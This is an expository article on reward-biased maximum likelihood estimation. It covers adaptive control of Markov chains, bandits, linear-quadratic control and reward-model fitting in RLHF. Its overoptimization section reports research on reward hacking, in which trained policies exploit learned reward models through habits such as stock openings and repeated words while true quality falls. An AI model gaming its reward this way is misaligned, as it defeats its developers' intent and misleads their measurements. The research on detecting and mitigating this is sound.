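# Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, from adaptive control to reward fitting in RLHF

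## Estimating a model and acting on it

Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE) is a method for learning how an unknown system works while earning reward from it. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. RBMLE also counts the reward a decision-maker could earn if the model were true, which biases the choice toward models that allow higher reward. P. R. Kumar and A. Becker introduced it in 1982 for controlled Markov chains, systems that move randomly between states with probabilities that depend on the action taken. Control theorists then extended it to linear and nonlinear systems, and around 2020 researchers revived it as a family of bandit algorithms. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history. Since 2024, researchers have fitted reward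 models for large language models with a term of the same form. Some add the term to make the language model try unfamiliar responses, while others subtract it to keep the language model away from responses whose high scores rest on little data.

### Policies, value and regret

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest problem that requires one is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Pulling an arm gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean, and the player sees only that arm's reward. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees some information, such as a user's prompt, before each choice.

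A Markov decision process adds a state. The action taken in the current state determines the immediate reward and also the probabilities of the next state, so a poor reward now can be the price of a better position later. "Controlled Markov chain" is the control engineer's name for the same object. If $\theta$ stands for a set of transition probabilities and $\pi$ for a policy, the average reward $J(\theta,\pi)$ is the total reward over $T$ steps divided by $T$, as $T$ grows without limit. The optimal value of the model $\theta$ is the best average any policy could reach if $\theta$ were true:

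$$J^*(\theta)=\max_\pi J(\theta,\pi).$$

Given a model, one can compute $J^*$ without further data. Other formulations replace the long-run average with a discounted sum or the total over a fixed number of steps, and $J^*$ is then the best value of that quantity.

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the true model $p$. It equals $T J^*(p)$ minus the learner's expected total reward over $T$ steps. In a bandit, regret is the sum, over all inferior arms, of the number of pulls times the gap between that arm's mean and the best mean. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, forty pulls of the worse one add 8 units of regret. If a learner's average reward approaches the optimum, its regret grows more slowly than $T$ but can still become very large. In 1985, T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that the best possible growth rate for regret in bandits is proportional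 to $\log T$.

### Likelihood and certainty equivalence

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and has given 1 in 7 of 10 pulls. If its true chance of giving 1 is $q$, the probability of that exact sequence is $q^7(1-q)^3$. The likelihood is this expression treated as a function of $q$, with the data held fixed. It is about 0.00098 at $q=0.5$ and reaches its maximum of about 0.0022 at $q=0.7$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.7. In practice one works with the logarithm, which turns products over data points into sums and has its maximum at the same $q$. Here the two log-likelihoods are −6.93 and −6.11. In a Markov decision process, the same method estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times that taking a given action in a given state led to a given next state.

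The obvious next step is to plan as if the estimate were correct. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, and machine-learning researchers call it the plug-in or model-based approach. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes it as building an empirical model from the counts and then computing the optimal policy of that model. This works very well with a simulator that supplies samples of every action in every state.

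Estimation can go wrong when the learner's own choices determine which data it collects. If an arm looks bad after two unlucky pulls, the learner stops pulling it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The result is closed-loop identification, meaning the learner knows accurately how the system behaves under the actions it actually takes but may hold false beliefs about all the others. Certainty equivalence can therefore settle permanently on an inferior policy, a failure Kumar and Becker set out to fix.

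### Optimism and pessimism

Two arms can have the same estimated mean and very different amounts of data behind it. Optimism treats an uncertain arm as better than its estimate, so that the learner tries it. The standard example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give it for rewards with unit Gaussian noise: after $N(a)$ pulls of arm $a$, score the arm by its average reward so far plus

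$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(T^2/\delta)}{N(a)}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error, and pull the arm with the highest score. A rule of this kind, which scores each arm from its own history and plays the top scorer, is an index policy. The bonus for an arm with 2 pulls is about seven times the bonus for an arm with 100. If the neglected arm is good, the learner finds out. If it is bad, the extra pulls shrink the bonus and the arm drops out of contention.

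That self-correction depends on being able to collect more data. Chen and colleagues give an example with a fixed dataset, which contains $N-1$ samples of arm 1, whose true mean is 1, and one sample of arm 2, whose true mean is 0. A learner who picks the arm with the higher sample average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large $N$ is, because the single sample from arm 2 can exceed arm 1's average even when that average is accurate. Adding a bonus for uncertainty would increase this loss.

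Pessimism reverses the adjustment by subtracting a penalty of the same shape. In this example, the resulting lower confidence bound rule picks arm 1 with high probability once $N$ is large. In general, its performance depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions a given policy would take. For a bandit, the relevant number is $C^*$, one divided by the share of the data that comes from the best arm. Chen and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity that shrinks like $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Poor coverage of inferior arms does little harm because the penalty already steers the learner away from them.

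### Confidence sets and weighted values

Bonuses for individual arms require a measure of uncertainty for each arm. A confidence set is more general, and contains every model whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin $b$ of the best. An optimistic learner finds the model in this set with the largest $J^*$ and acts on it, while a pessimistic learner guards against the models in the set under which its policy would do badly. Neither learner considers differences in fit among the models in the set.

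RBMLE maximizes the log-likelihood plus $\alpha J^*$, where $J^*$ is the model's optimal value and $\alpha$ is the bias weight, without restricting the search to a confidence set. It can therefore choose a model that fits the data worse if that model's value is high enough. The chosen model must score at least as well on this sum as the maximum likelihood estimate, so its log-likelihood can be lower by at most $\alpha$ times its gain in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so the chosen model belongs to the confidence set of models whose log-likelihood is within $\alpha$ of the maximum. It need not be the most optimistic model in that set.

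In *Maximize to Explore*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm of this type in which $\alpha$ is set in advance and stays the same for every episode. They distinguish it from a Lagrange multiplier, which converts a constraint into a term of the objective, because a true multiplier would depend on the data and require an inner optimization to find it. They regard this difference as the practical advantage, since standard deep-learning tools can attempt to maximize one unconstrained sum, whereas searching a data-dependent set of neural networks for the most optimistic member is very hard.

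### Fitting rewards to human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The language model is the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into rewards by assuming that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

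$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and an advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. For a dataset $\mathcal D$ of comparisons in which $y_+$ beat $y_-$, the negative log-likelihood of a reward function $r$ is

$$\ell(r,\mathcal D)=-\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),$$

and the usual reward model is the $r$ that minimizes it. Only differences enter. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing in $\ell$ but raises the attainable reward, so any method that puts a value term into the fit must first pin down the level, which researchers do by setting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy to zero.

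The second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before RLHF. The objective is the KL-regularized value

$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and $\beta>0$ sets the price of departing from the reference. The best policy has an exact formula. Define

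$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(r,x)},$$

with $Z(r,x)$ the sum of the numerator over all responses. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(r,\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E[\log Z(r,x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)]$. The last term vanishes only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is optimal and $J^*(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E[\log Z(r,x)]$. The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 1. With $\beta=1$ the optimal policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1, and with $\beta=0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1.

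Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(r,x).$$

The second part is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry likelihood. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

$$-\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

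DPO thus fits a reward model without ever storing one separately.

In offline RLHF, the comparisons are a fixed dataset. In online RLHF, the current policy writes new responses during training, annotators or a scoring model compare them, and the results are added to the dataset. By the reasoning about bandits, the online setting calls for optimism and the offline setting for pessimism. Optimism and pessimism both normally require a measure of uncertainty, but Cen and colleagues (2024) note in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that confidence intervals are difficult to construct for any neural network, let alone a large language model.

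### Overoptimization

Optimizing a policy against a learned reward eventually stops improving the true quality of its responses and may lower it. This is called overoptimization, or often reward hacking. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute it to a combination of two things: training moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the data, and the learned reward is least reliable there. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. Minimizing the DPO loss drives the probability of the second response to zero, but the loss does not depend on how the rest is split between the first and the third. A policy that gives those two responses equal probability therefore minimizes the loss, even though its average true reward is 0.5, compared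 with 0.675 for the reference policy, whose probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

Developers now train many language models mainly on rewards that a program can verify, such as unit tests for code, and these rewards can be optimized for much longer. Preference reward models are still used for tasks with no such check. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two of these tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, each with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The reward-model score kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

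Language models graded the benchmarks, so the results call for some caution, though the counselling score also fell under two alternative judges. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the exploited habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the counselling reward model, but saw the same rise and fall. The policy had found mostly different habits to exploit. Both reward models were about 78.5% accurate on held-out comparisons, so this measure did not reveal the problem.

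### One objective with two signs

Write $m$ for whatever is unknown, whether transition probabilities, the mean rewards of arms or a reward function over responses, and $L(m)$ for the likelihood of all the data under $m$. The estimate in every case solves

$$\min_m\;\Big\{-\log L(m)\;-\;s\,\alpha\,J^*(m)\Big\},\qquad \alpha>0,\quad s=+1\text{ or }-1.$$

With $s=+1$ this is RBMLE, which favours models with high optimal value, while $s=-1$ disfavours them. Cen and colleagues wrote the objective for RLHF with an explicit sign, which is positive in the online setting and negative in the offline setting.

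Published versions differ in ways that affect comparisons between their weights. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, add $\alpha J^*$ to the log-likelihood, as here. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes the method as multiplying the likelihood by $J^*$ raised to the power $\alpha$, which adds $\alpha\log J^*$ to the log-likelihood. Mete and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to multiply any strictly increasing function of $J^*$. If an author instead averages the log-likelihood over $n$ data points and gives the value term a coefficient $c$, the equivalent weight for the summed log-likelihood is $\alpha=nc$.

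A two-armed bandit shows the effect of the sign $s$. One arm has paid 70 times in 100 pulls and the other once in 2, so the maximum likelihood estimates are 0.70 and 0.50, and certainty equivalence plays the first arm. $J^*$ is the larger of the two payout probabilities. With $\alpha=10$ and $s=+1$, raising the estimate for the arm with little data increases $J^*$ with the smallest loss of likelihood. The solution therefore puts the second arm at 0.91 and leaves the first at 0.70, and the learner tries the second arm. With $s=-1$, the solution lowers the first arm to 0.68 and leaves the second at 0.50, so the learner keeps playing the first. If there were ten times as much data in the same proportions, the same $\alpha$ with $s=+1$ would raise the first arm only to 0.702 and the learner would no longer try the second, because a fixed $\alpha$ loses influence as data accumulate.

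The methods share a formula, but it is an open question how much else carries over from Kumar and Becker's 1982 method to the preference-fitting objectives. Cen and colleagues say that they drew inspiration from Kumar and Becker and from the later bandit work, and that they extended the idea to the offline setting. In their 2024 work on overoptimization, Liu and colleagues instead arrived at a penalty on value from the literature on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and Becker were correcting an error that arises when a controller learns from the consequences of its own actions, and an offline dataset contains no such feedback loop.

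## Kumar and Becker's adaptive controller for Markov chains

### From dual control to closed-loop identification

Control engineers faced the trade-off between learning about a system and controlling it well long before machine-learning researchers did. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that the input to an unknown system both regulates the system and excites it, which lets the engineer see how it responds. He called this dual control. In principle, a controller can solve the problem exactly by keeping a probability for every possible model, updating these probabilities after each observation, and using dynamic programming to weigh an input's immediate reward against the future value of the information it produces. But the computation has to cover every set of probabilities that could arise, which is infeasible for most systems. In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) worked on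 approximations for nonlinear systems in which the controller would still plan its future learning.

In the same year Petr Mandl studied the cheaper approach, certainty equivalence, for a controller that updates its maximum likelihood estimate at every step. Write $\theta(x,y,u)$ for the probability, under model $\theta$, of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ after action $u$. Mandl proved that the estimates converge to the truth if any two different models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in the set under consideration satisfy

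$$\theta(x,\cdot,u)\neq\theta'(x,\cdot,u)\quad\text{for every state } x \text{ and action } u.$$

Under this identifiability condition, every action in every state helps distinguish any two models, so the controller learns whichever action it takes. The condition is very strong. Mete and colleagues (2020) point out that even a two-armed bandit violates it, because pulling one arm reveals nothing about the other.

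Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without the condition. They took a finite set of models, attached a fixed policy to each, and had the controller follow whichever policy belonged to the current maximum likelihood estimate. They proved that the estimate converges to a model $\bar\theta$, with policy $\bar\pi$, such that

$$\bar\theta(x,y,\bar\pi(x))=p(x,y,\bar\pi(x))\quad\text{for all } x,y,$$

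where $p$ is the true model. This is the exact form of closed-loop identification. Nothing in the result makes $\bar\pi$ a good policy for the true system.

The ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true model's likelihood explains why the estimates behave this way. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by a factor whose average, over next states drawn from $p$, is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds $K$ is therefore at most $1/K$. For example, the chance that a given wrong model's log-likelihood ever exceeds the true model's by more than 5 is below 0.7%. If the controller keeps taking actions for which the two models make different predictions, the wrong model's log-likelihood falls increasingly far behind, and that model cannot remain the estimate. But if the controller's own policy never takes those actions, a wrong model that is ahead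 by chance can stay ahead indefinitely.

### Two arms and two models

The simplest case of the problem is a bandit, which is a Markov decision process with a single state. Suppose the true success rates of two arms are (0.5, 0.8), and the learner knows only that the rates are either these or (0.5, 0.3). Arm 2 is better under the true model, but arm 1 is better under the other.

The learner starts with arm 2 and the pull fails. A failure has probability 0.2 under the true model and 0.7 under the rival, so the rival now leads by $\ln 3.5=1.25$ in log-likelihood. Under certainty equivalence, the learner switches to arm 1. Both models give that arm a success rate of 0.5, so further pulls don't change the lead. The learner therefore stays on arm 1 forever and earns, on average, 0.3 less per step than it would from arm 2.

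A certainty-equivalent learner that starts on arm 2 gets stuck on arm 1 about 41% of the time. This happens if the first pull fails, which has a 20% chance, but also after other sequences, such as a success followed by a failure.

Errors in the other direction do not persist. If the rival were (0.9, 0.8), a learner who adopted it would pull arm 1 expecting a success rate of 0.9 but see 0.5. The rival would lose about 0.51 in log-likelihood per pull, on average, and the learner would soon drop it. Overestimating the best available reward leads the learner to take the action that reveals the error, while underestimating it can keep the learner from trying the action that would.

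### The one-sided bias

That asymmetry holds for controlled Markov chains generally, and the proof takes one line once closed-loop identification is in place. Let $\bar\pi$ be the optimal policy for the limiting estimate $\bar\theta$. Then

$$J^*(\bar\theta)=J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi)=J(p,\bar\pi)\le J^*(p).$$

The first equality holds because $\bar\pi$ is optimal for $\bar\theta$. The second follows from closed-loop identification, because a policy's long-run average reward depends only on the transitions that occur under that policy, and $\bar\theta$ gives the correct probabilities for those that occur under $\bar\pi$. The inequality holds because no policy can earn more than the optimum in the true system. In the two-arm example, the chain becomes $0.5=0.5=0.5\le 0.8$.

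So the optimal value under the limiting estimate can be lower than the true one but never higher. Hung and colleagues describe this as a bias of maximum likelihood in favour of parameters with smaller reward. The bias comes from the feedback between estimate and action. If the controller had pulled each arm a thousand times regardless of its estimate, the same estimator would almost certainly have picked the right model.

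### The 1982 estimator

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, countered the bias with one in the opposite direction. At time $t$ the controller computes

$$\hat\theta(t)\in\arg\max_{\theta}\left\{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\log\theta(x_s,x_{s+1},u_s)+\alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta)\right\}$$

and then takes the action that is optimal for $\hat\theta(t)$ in the current state. Only the estimate differs from certainty equivalence. The original paper measured performance by average cost, so its version of the term favours models with low optimal cost, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.

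The bias weight has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\alpha(t)\to\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha(t)}{t}\to 0.$$

Both $\log t$ and $\sqrt t$ qualify. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-likelihood over time, so the equivalent condition is that the coefficient tends to zero while $t$ times the coefficient tends to infinity.

Suppose the earlier learner, who has seen one failure on arm 2, uses $\alpha(t)=\log t$. The true model has an optimal value of 0.8 and the rival 0.5, so the value term gives the true model an advantage of $0.3\log t$. This exceeds the rival's lead of 1.25 once $\log t$ passes 4.18, at about step 65. By then the learner has lost about 19 units of reward. It returns to arm 2 only because the weight has grown, and new pulls then begin to supply evidence in that arm's favour.

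The weight $\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit because any constant weight can fail. With $\alpha=4$, the bonus for the true model is 1.2, and one failure still locks the learner onto arm 1. With a larger constant, it would take more failures to do this, but a long enough run of early failures always has a positive probability.

The other condition keeps it from growing too fast. Add a third model with success rates (0.9, 0.8), and let the weight grow linearly, $\alpha(t)=ct$. The new model's optimal value is 0.9, so each step increases its bonus over the truth by $0.1c$. While the learner acts on this model it pulls arm 1, and each pull costs the model

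$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

in log-likelihood relative to the truth. If $c$ is above about 5.1, the bonus grows faster than the evidence against the model. The learner goes on pulling arm 1 indefinitely, earning 0.5 per step and expecting 0.9, although the data contradict that expectation more strongly with every pull.

A smaller $c$ does not solve the problem, because the learner keeps returning to arm 1. It pulls arm 1 until the evidence outweighs the bonus, then pulls arm 2 until the bonus has grown enough to outweigh the evidence again. In the long run it spends about $c/5.1$ of its time on arm 1, or roughly a fifth when $c=1$. This share falls to zero only if the weight grows more slowly than $t$.

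### Why the average reward reaches the optimum

The proof uses each condition on $\alpha$ for one purpose. It is easiest to follow when the set of models is finite and contains the true model, which is the case Kumar and Becker treated.

Start with a model whose optimal value falls short of the true one by some $\delta>0$. The estimator prefers it to the truth only if its lead in log-likelihood is at least $\alpha(t)\delta$. By Ville's inequality that lead never exceeds some finite bound, which differs from one run to the next. Since $\alpha(t)\to\infty$, there comes a time after which $\alpha(t)\delta$ is always above the bound, and the estimator never picks that model again. With finitely many models there is a last such time for all of them together. From then on

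$$J^*(\hat\theta(t))\ge J^*(p).$$

The remaining case is a model whose value is high enough but whose predictions are wrong under its own policy, like (0.9, 0.8) in the example. Suppose the controller used such a model for a fixed share of all steps. At each visit to a state where its predictions are wrong, the model would on average lose log-likelihood relative to the true model. The theory assumes irreducibility, roughly that the system keeps returning to every state under any policy, so these losses would grow in proportion to $t$. The bonus is at most a constant times $\alpha(t)$, which is small compared with $t$, so it could not offset the losses, and the controller would have stopped choosing the model. Any model $\bar\theta$ that the controller keeps using for a positive share of the time must therefore correctly predict the transitions under its own policy $\bar\pi$.

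Together these facts give

$$J^*(p)\le J^*(\bar\theta)=J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi)=J(p,\bar\pi)\le J^*(p).$$

The two ends of this chain are equal, so all its terms are equal, and $\bar\pi$ earns the optimal average reward in the true system. Maximum likelihood alone gives every step except the left inequality, which comes from the value term.

The conclusion concerns long-run shares of time, so an inferior policy can still come back infinitely often. Hung and colleagues state it for "frequent" limit points, meaning limits that the estimate approaches along a set of times with positive density. With $\alpha(t)=\log t$, the learner selects the model (0.9, 0.8) again whenever the logarithm has grown enough for the reward bias to outweigh the model's lower likelihood, so it never stops pulling arm 1. It pulls that arm only a few times in the first million steps, and the effect on the average reward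 vanishes.

The estimate also does not have to converge to the true model. *Optimistic World Models* attributes this stronger result, in the averaged sense, to Kumar and Becker, but the chain of inequalities does not prove it. Suppose the learner must choose between the true model (0.5, 0.8) and the false model (0.3, 0.8), and an early pull of arm 1 failed. The false model then leads by 0.34 in log-likelihood. Both models have an optimal value of 0.8, so the value term favors neither. Both also call for arm 2 and give it the same success probability, so pulling it does not change the lead. The false estimate can therefore last forever, but it does no harm because the learner plays the right arm. The method removes errors that reduce long-run reward and can leave other errors in place.

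### Larger sets of models

Engineers seldom have a finite list of models that is guaranteed to include the true one. Kumar and Lin (1982), in *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains*, removed this requirement later in the same year. Their controller needs no prior information about the transition probabilities except a list of the transitions that cannot happen, which engineers usually get from the modelling process. It still attains the average cost that would be optimal if the probabilities were known.

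The extension needed a new argument because the one for finitely many models fails when there are infinitely many. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain the difficulty for linear systems, where it proved even harder to overcome. Any one wrong model can gain only a finite advantage over the true model. If there are finitely many models, the largest of these advantages is also finite, and a slowly growing bias eventually exceeds it. With infinitely many models, there may be no largest advantage. At any given moment some model fits the random variation in the data better than the true model does, and which model that is keeps changing.

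In 1990 Vivek Borkar extended a variant of the scheme to Markov chains with countably many states and compact sets of actions and possible parameter vectors. In 1991 Borkar treated controlled diffusions, which move continuously under random disturbance. Mete and colleagues list both results among a longer series of extensions, all of which established that the long-run average is optimal.

Computation becomes harder as the set of models grows. For a finite list, the engineer solves one control problem per model in advance, stores the values of $J^*$, and afterwards only has to update likelihoods. For a continuous set, the controller has to search over models, and evaluating each candidate requires solving a control problem. *Optimistic World Models* replaces this search with gradient steps. The algorithm simulates trajectories from a neural-network model of the environment and adds a training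 term that raises the probability of simulated transitions that led to better-than-expected reward. The usual training term keeps the model close to the recorded data. On Atari100K, a benchmark of video games with little training data, adding the new term to DreamerV3 raised the mean score from 97% to 153% of the human reference level. It did not change the score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring exploration. The term uses the reward of the current policy instead of the optimal value, so the 1982 proof does not cover it, and the evidence for its benefit is experimental.

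### Forced exploration

The simplest way to keep a controller learning without the value term is to make it occasionally try other actions, whatever its current estimate. In linear control, as Campi and Kumar describe, engineers add a small random signal, called dither, to the input or occasionally break the feedback loop. These disturbances must be small or infrequent enough not to raise the average cost.

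For Markov chains, Rajeev Agrawal (1991) combined certainty equivalence with a forcing scheme of this kind. During the forced steps, the controller follows a fixed randomized policy, and it computes the maximum likelihood estimate from the observations in those steps. The probability of a wrong estimate then falls exponentially, and Agrawal used the bound on this probability to set the rate of forcing.

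Duncan, Pasik-Duncan and Stettner (1998), in *Discretized Maximum Likelihood and Almost Optimal Adaptive Control of Ergodic Markov Models*, replaced the continuous parameter set with a finite grid and prepared a finite family of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each parameter. Their controller usually uses the policy that suits the current estimate, but with a small fixed probability it uses one of the others. Because this random exploration never stops, the controller is only almost optimal. The approach let them relax some of the technical assumptions in earlier work on cost-biased estimation, including one on how smoothly the drift of a diffusion depends on the unknown parameter.

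In the two-arm example, a learner that pulls the other arm 1% of the time also escapes the false model. After the first failure, two forced pulls of arm 2, which take about 200 steps on average, make the true model the most likely again if both succeed. The learner then spends 1% of its pulls on arm 1 and will keep losing 0.003 per step unless it forces pulls less often over time.

The value term is useful mainly because it directs the experiments. Suppose there were a third arm with a success rate of 0.1 under every model in the set. Forced exploration would keep testing it, but a reward-biased learner would never pull it, since no model in the set makes it the best arm. According to Mete and colleagues, RBMLE was the first learning algorithm that does not assume a prior distribution over models to achieve the optimal long-run average without forced exploration. The drawback is that the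 learner relies on its set of models. If the true system lies outside the set, neither the bound on a wrong model's lead nor the chain of inequalities applies, whereas forced pulls would still produce data that could reveal the mistake.

### The rate of learning and the choice of weight

The phrase "truly optimal" in the 1982 abstract refers to an average over infinite time, so the theorem guarantees only that regret grows more slowly than $T$. Regret of $\log T$, $\sqrt T$ or $T/\log T$ would each be consistent with the theorem, although at one million steps these are about 14, 1,000 and 72,000.

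It also lets the engineer choose $\alpha$ almost freely. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, call the permitted options very broad and note that not all of them lead to regret of the best possible order. The two-arm example shows how much the choice matters. In the table, the middle column gives the step at which the true model overtakes the rival (0.5, 0.3) after a single failure on arm 2. The last column gives the approximate number of times the inflated model (0.9, 0.8) causes arm 1 to be pulled in the first million steps.

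| Weight $\alpha(t)$ | Recovery from one early failure | Pulls wasted on the inflated model |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\log t$ | about step $10^{28}$ | a few |
| $\log t$ | about step 65 | a few |
| $\sqrt t$ | step 18 | about 200 |
| $t/\log t$ | step 10 | about 14,000 |

Every weight in the table satisfies both conditions and leads to the optimal average reward, but a learner with $\alpha(t)=\log\log t$ takes so long to recover that in practice it never does.

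Even $\log t$ is less safe than it looks here. If the learner returns to arm 2 at step 65 and the pull fails again, the rival's lead doubles to 2.5, and the next attempt does not come until about step 4,200. Each further consecutive failure is five times less likely but makes the wait 65 times longer. The expected loss therefore grows at least as fast as $T^{0.61}$, far above the logarithmic growth that Lai and Robbins showed to be attainable in bandits.

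A larger multiple of the logarithm fixes this. With $\alpha(t)=4\log t$, the rival can still be the estimate at step $t$ only if its lead exceeds $1.2\log t$, which by Ville's inequality has probability at most $t^{-1.2}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the expected loss in the problem with two models stays bounded. But the multiplier has to exceed $1/0.3$, where 0.3 is the difference in optimal value between the two models. If the difference were 0.03, the multiplier would have to exceed 33. A learner who does not know which models are close rivals cannot determine a large enough multiplier from the 1982 conditions.

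Research on rates for controlled Markov chains began within the decade, when Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989) looked for efficient schemes for an unknown parameter in a finite set, in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains*. The reward-biased estimator had already produced a simple index rule for arms with success-or-failure rewards in 1981, but Liu and colleagues were the first to analyze its regret, nearly four decades after the original proof.

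## Cost-biased estimation in linear-quadratic control

Aircraft and industrial plants rarely have a short list of states, so control engineers usually describe them with linear equations. The state $x_t$ is a vector, such as a drone's positions and velocities, and the input $u_t$ is another, such as its accelerations. They evolve as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_{t+1},$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is random noise. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$ for known matrices $Q$ and $R$, so the controller pays both for letting the state drift from zero and for the effort of pushing it back. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic problem.

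If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t=Kx_t$. The engineer finds $K$ by solving the Riccati equation for a matrix $P$:

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA,\qquad K=-(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

When the noise components are uncorrelated and each has unit variance, the lowest attainable average cost is $J^*(A,B)=\operatorname{tr}P$. Because $J^*$ is now a cost, optimism means favouring models with a low $J^*$.

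### How least squares gets stuck

With Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood becomes least squares. The estimate minimizes

$$V_t(A,B)=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\lVert x_{s+1}-Ax_s-Bu_s\rVert^2,$$

which is −2 times the log-likelihood, up to a constant. But while the controller applies $u_t=Kx_t$, the next state is $(A+BK)x_t$ plus noise, so the data reveal only the sum $A+BK$. For any matrix $M$ of the right shape, the model $(A-MK,\;B+M)$ gives the same sum. Its optimal controller may be quite different.

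*Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (Campi, 1997) gives an example with one state and one input, $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_{t+1}$, and a cost of $\tfrac{25}{24}x^2+u^2$. The engineer knows that $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and that $b=(8a-3)/5$. In the true system $a=0$ and $b=-0.6$, so the best input is zero and the average cost is 25/24, or about 1.04.

Suppose the system starts at $x_1=1$ with no input. The next state is pure noise, and least squares picks the $a$ closest to it. With probability 16%, the noise exceeds 1 and the estimate is $a=b=1$, for which the optimal controller is $u=-\tfrac58x$. Under this controller, all candidates predict the same next state, because $a-\tfrac58b=\tfrac38$ for each of them. Later observations therefore cannot change the estimate, and the average cost stays at 5/3 per step, 60% above the optimum.

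The cost-biased estimator adds the optimal cost to the squared error and minimizes

$$V_t(A,B)+\mu_t\,J^*(A,B).$$

With unit-variance noise, $\mu_t$ is twice the bias weight $\alpha(t)$. In Campi's example, the true model has the lowest $J^*$ of all the candidates and the wrong estimate has the highest, which is consistent with the one-sided bias of closed-loop identification. If the first noise value is 1.5, the wrong model keeps the best score until $\mu_t$ reaches about 2.2. The estimate then jumps to $a\approx0.36$. The controller for that model applies almost no input, and the new observations move the estimate toward the true model.

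### From a finite list to a continuous set

P. R. Kumar proved in 1983 that cost-biased estimation attains the optimal average cost in linear-quadratic control when the set of candidate models is finite. Campi and Kumar extended this result in 1998 to compact (closed and bounded) sets. In such a set, some wrong model always fits the noise better than the true model does.

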